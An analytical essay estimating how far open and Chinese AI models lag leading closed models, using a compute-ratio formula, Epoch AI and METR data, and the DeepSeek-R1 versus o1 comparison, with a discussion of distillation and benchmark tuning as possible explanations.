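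Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of task a model can complete half the time, using data from METR. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. The formula for converting a compute ratio works here as well:

log₂ 1.74 × 5.5 months ≈ 0.80 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla reports this backward lag. The open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so the forward lag would be only 3.1 months. The blogger scaling01 found the opposite for Chinese models, with a forward lag about twice the backward one. These analyses differ on whether followers are now improving faster or more slowly than the leaders did.

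### Running the formula backwards

Compute gaps between the companies look large compared with these lags. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. OpenAI's advantage over them was even larger.

Suppose a tenfold gap really does produce a seven-month lag. Solving the lead formula for the growth factor gives

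growth factor = R^(12 / lag in months) = 10^(12/7) ≈ 52x a year

Training compute grows about 5x a year, which leaves a factor of 10.4 to be explained by better methods. Anson Ho's best guess for that factor was 10x, so the formula seems to fit the data closely.

The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. There is one equation, and the compute ratio, the yearly progress in methods and the diffusion delay are all uncertain. Almost any value of one can fit the seven-month lag if the others change to suit it. Adding the delay (d) and a saving from distillation (a factor of k), and solving for the yearly progress in methods, gives

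ln a = (ln R − ln k − L × ln g) / (L − d)

where L is the measured lag, and L and d are in years. The table uses L = 7 months and g = 5.

| Compute ratio (R) | Diffusion delay (d) | Saving from distillation (k) | Progress in methods needed (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None | 3.2x a year |
| 10 | None | None | 10x a year |
| 20 | None | None | 34x a year |
| 10 | 3 months | None | 60x a year |
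| 10 | 3 months | 3x | 2.2x a year |
| 10 | 6 months | 3x | 24x a year |

Halving the ratio to 5 lowers the required improvement in methods to about 3x a year, the conventional figure from 2024. A tenfold ratio with a three-month delay and a threefold saving from distillation is consistent with even slower progress. All these combinations give the same lag, so we can't tell from the lag which one is right. But we can rule out some others, such as a tenfold ratio with a six-month delay and no distillation, because methods would have to improve 13-million-fold a year.

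The growth rate of compute is also uncertain, and a backward lag depends on how fast the leader's compute grew. Between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2025, compute in most of the best models grew less than 1.6x a year. With g = 1.6, a tenfold compute ratio and no delay, methods would have to improve at least 32x a year to produce the same lag.

The measured lag ranges from 4 to 14 months, so a tenfold ratio implies growth of 1,000x a year at the minimum and 7x a year at the maximum.

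The ratio also covers company spending in 2025, including experiments and serving customers, while the lag is a three-year average for whichever Chinese model was best at the time. In the December 2025 data, the top Chinese scores belong to models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, not MiniMax or Z.ai. The tenfold figure combines two companies, so each one's gap with Anthropic was larger. If the two spent equal amounts, Anthropic outspent each by more than 20x, and the implied growth rate would be at least 170x a year instead of 52x.

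### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

Comparing a single pair of models avoids some of these mismatches, because the compute and the dates refer to the same two systems. DeepSeek's R1 reached its score on Raschka's chart 130 days after the first closed model to reach that score. That dates the closed model to September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the additional training.

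The tenfold ratio in this case isn't R, because the two models came out at different times. Better methods and data, including anything DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, have to account for all of it:

a = 10^(365/130) ≈ 640x a year

The implied rate is more than ten times the top of Ho's interval, partly because reasoning models were a one-time jump and partly because the dates exaggerate the speed. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If the model was ready three months earlier, the implied rate falls to 45x a year. If we count from OpenAI's first known work on the technique, ten months before the release, it falls to 7x.

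The compute estimate matters just as much. If o1 used a third of the compute in the speculative estimate, 640x becomes 29x with the same dates. And if that estimate has the error range Epoch AI normally gives speculative estimates, the ratio between the two models could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 370. OpenAI might have used less compute than DeepSeek, although that seems unlikely.

Another pair of models has better compute estimates and gives an even stranger result. In the Epoch AI data, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 141.8 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.6. Claude came out 93 days earlier and used about eight times as much compute. Taken literally, these figures imply that methods were improving nearly 4,000x a year.

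More likely, DeepSeek already used its compute more efficiently than Anthropic did, at least for the abilities these benchmarks measure. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the interval is so short that annualizing a difference between two companies gives an enormous yearly rate. R1 shows that a follower can match a leader's model within months on much less compute, but it is weak evidence of how long the next follower will take.

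### Why the lags might be so short

The measured lags could be short because methods really do improve 10x a year and spread quickly. There could also be other reasons, and several may apply at once.

Measured lags may be shorter than calculated leads because the gap between actual training runs is smaller than the gap between budgets. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5 took roughly 4.4 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, although the two Chinese models score almost the same on the ECI. If effective compute grows 15x a year (5x from compute and 3x from methods), a ratio of 4.4 gives a lag of 6.6 months with no delay, very close to the measured average. A ratio of 16 gives 12 months, which is well above that average. Smaller gaps between training runs could therefore fully explain the short measured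 lag or explain very little of it, depending on which Chinese model is the right comparison. The compute estimates for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 are speculative.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim of RAND used this reasoning to predict that China would probably match American models that year. China did not match them on the ECI, since no Chinese model had clearly passed o3 by December. Heim also expected chip export controls to have more effect as training clusters grew. For example, matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, which would use more energy and be harder to run as one system.

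Followers may also be training on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. If effective compute grows 52x a year, cutting the compute a follower needs to a third would shorten the lag by about three months.

Some outsiders look for signs of distillation by finding words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and comparing them with those of other models. Judging by these comparisons, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's outputs. Shared vocabulary can be evidence of where training text came from, but it doesn't show how much compute that text saved.

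Benchmarks may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares results from 17 benchmarks. Open models are roughly four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, which developers can't train on directly. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

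That difference greatly changes the backward calculation. With a tenfold compute ratio, the five-month lag on public tests implies growth of about 250x a year, and the nine-month lag on private tests implies 22x. After dividing by 5x for compute, progress in methods would be 50x a year using the public tests and 4.3x using the private ones.

A narrow focus can raise scores without any cheating. Z.ai's flagship models handle only text, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says helps them compete on benchmarks, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to support far more kinds of use. According to *my bets on open models mid 2026*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks closed models are usually more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Mantell and Stewart similarly report that when Epoch AI's staff gave six models tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even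 on well-defined tasks, where the best closed models did well.

Release dates can also understate the lag. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies typically finish a model three months before release and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the true average lag was ten months instead of seven. A tenfold ratio would then imply growth of 16x a year, which fits 5x from compute and just over 3x from methods. If both sides wait equally long, the published lag is right.

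### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most useful information would be the total training compute of a few leading models on each side, including later training stages. If the true ratio were near 4, ordinary progress in methods could explain a seven-month lag, but if it were 15 or more, something else would have to make up the difference. The companies have this information, but most don't publish it.

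It would help almost as much if each developer reported when a model finished training and when it first reached its published scores. Researchers could then measure lags between finished models and check whether American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing them.

To test for benchmark tuning, evaluators could give open and closed models new, unpublished tasks of the same kind as the public ones. If the lag grew from five months to nine on the new tasks, tuning would be the likely cause. The existing comparison doesn't quite show that tuning is the cause, because the private and public benchmarks measure different abilities. Closed models may be further ahead on the abilities that the private benchmarks test.

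The effect of distillation is harder to isolate. The cleanest experiment would train the same model twice with the same compute, once with a leader's outputs and once without, and compare the results on tasks left out of training. There may also be a natural experiment when a company withholds a strong model from the public. If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should take longer to match a restricted model than a public one.

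Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which allows a comparison of a restricted model with a released one. By October, GLM-5.3 had matched neither on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The comparison will be informative only if open models pass GPT-5.5 and then take unusually long to pass Mythos. Some extra time would be normal, because Mythos scored three points higher than GPT-5.5.

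Changes over time are another test. Lambert was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he expects closed developers to dominate in at least one area, possibly by training directly on feedback from users. Epoch AI's Ho explains the steady lag more simply, saying that the overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much either. Ho thinks the gap could widen soon as American companies finish enormous new data centers, and quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI may already be growing.

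If compute explains the lags, they should lengthen as the ratio between the largest training runs grows, first on new and private tests. A rise from 10x to 30x would add roughly three to five months. If lags on those tests stayed the same despite the rise, followers would have to be compensating in some other way, such as by copying faster or distilling more.
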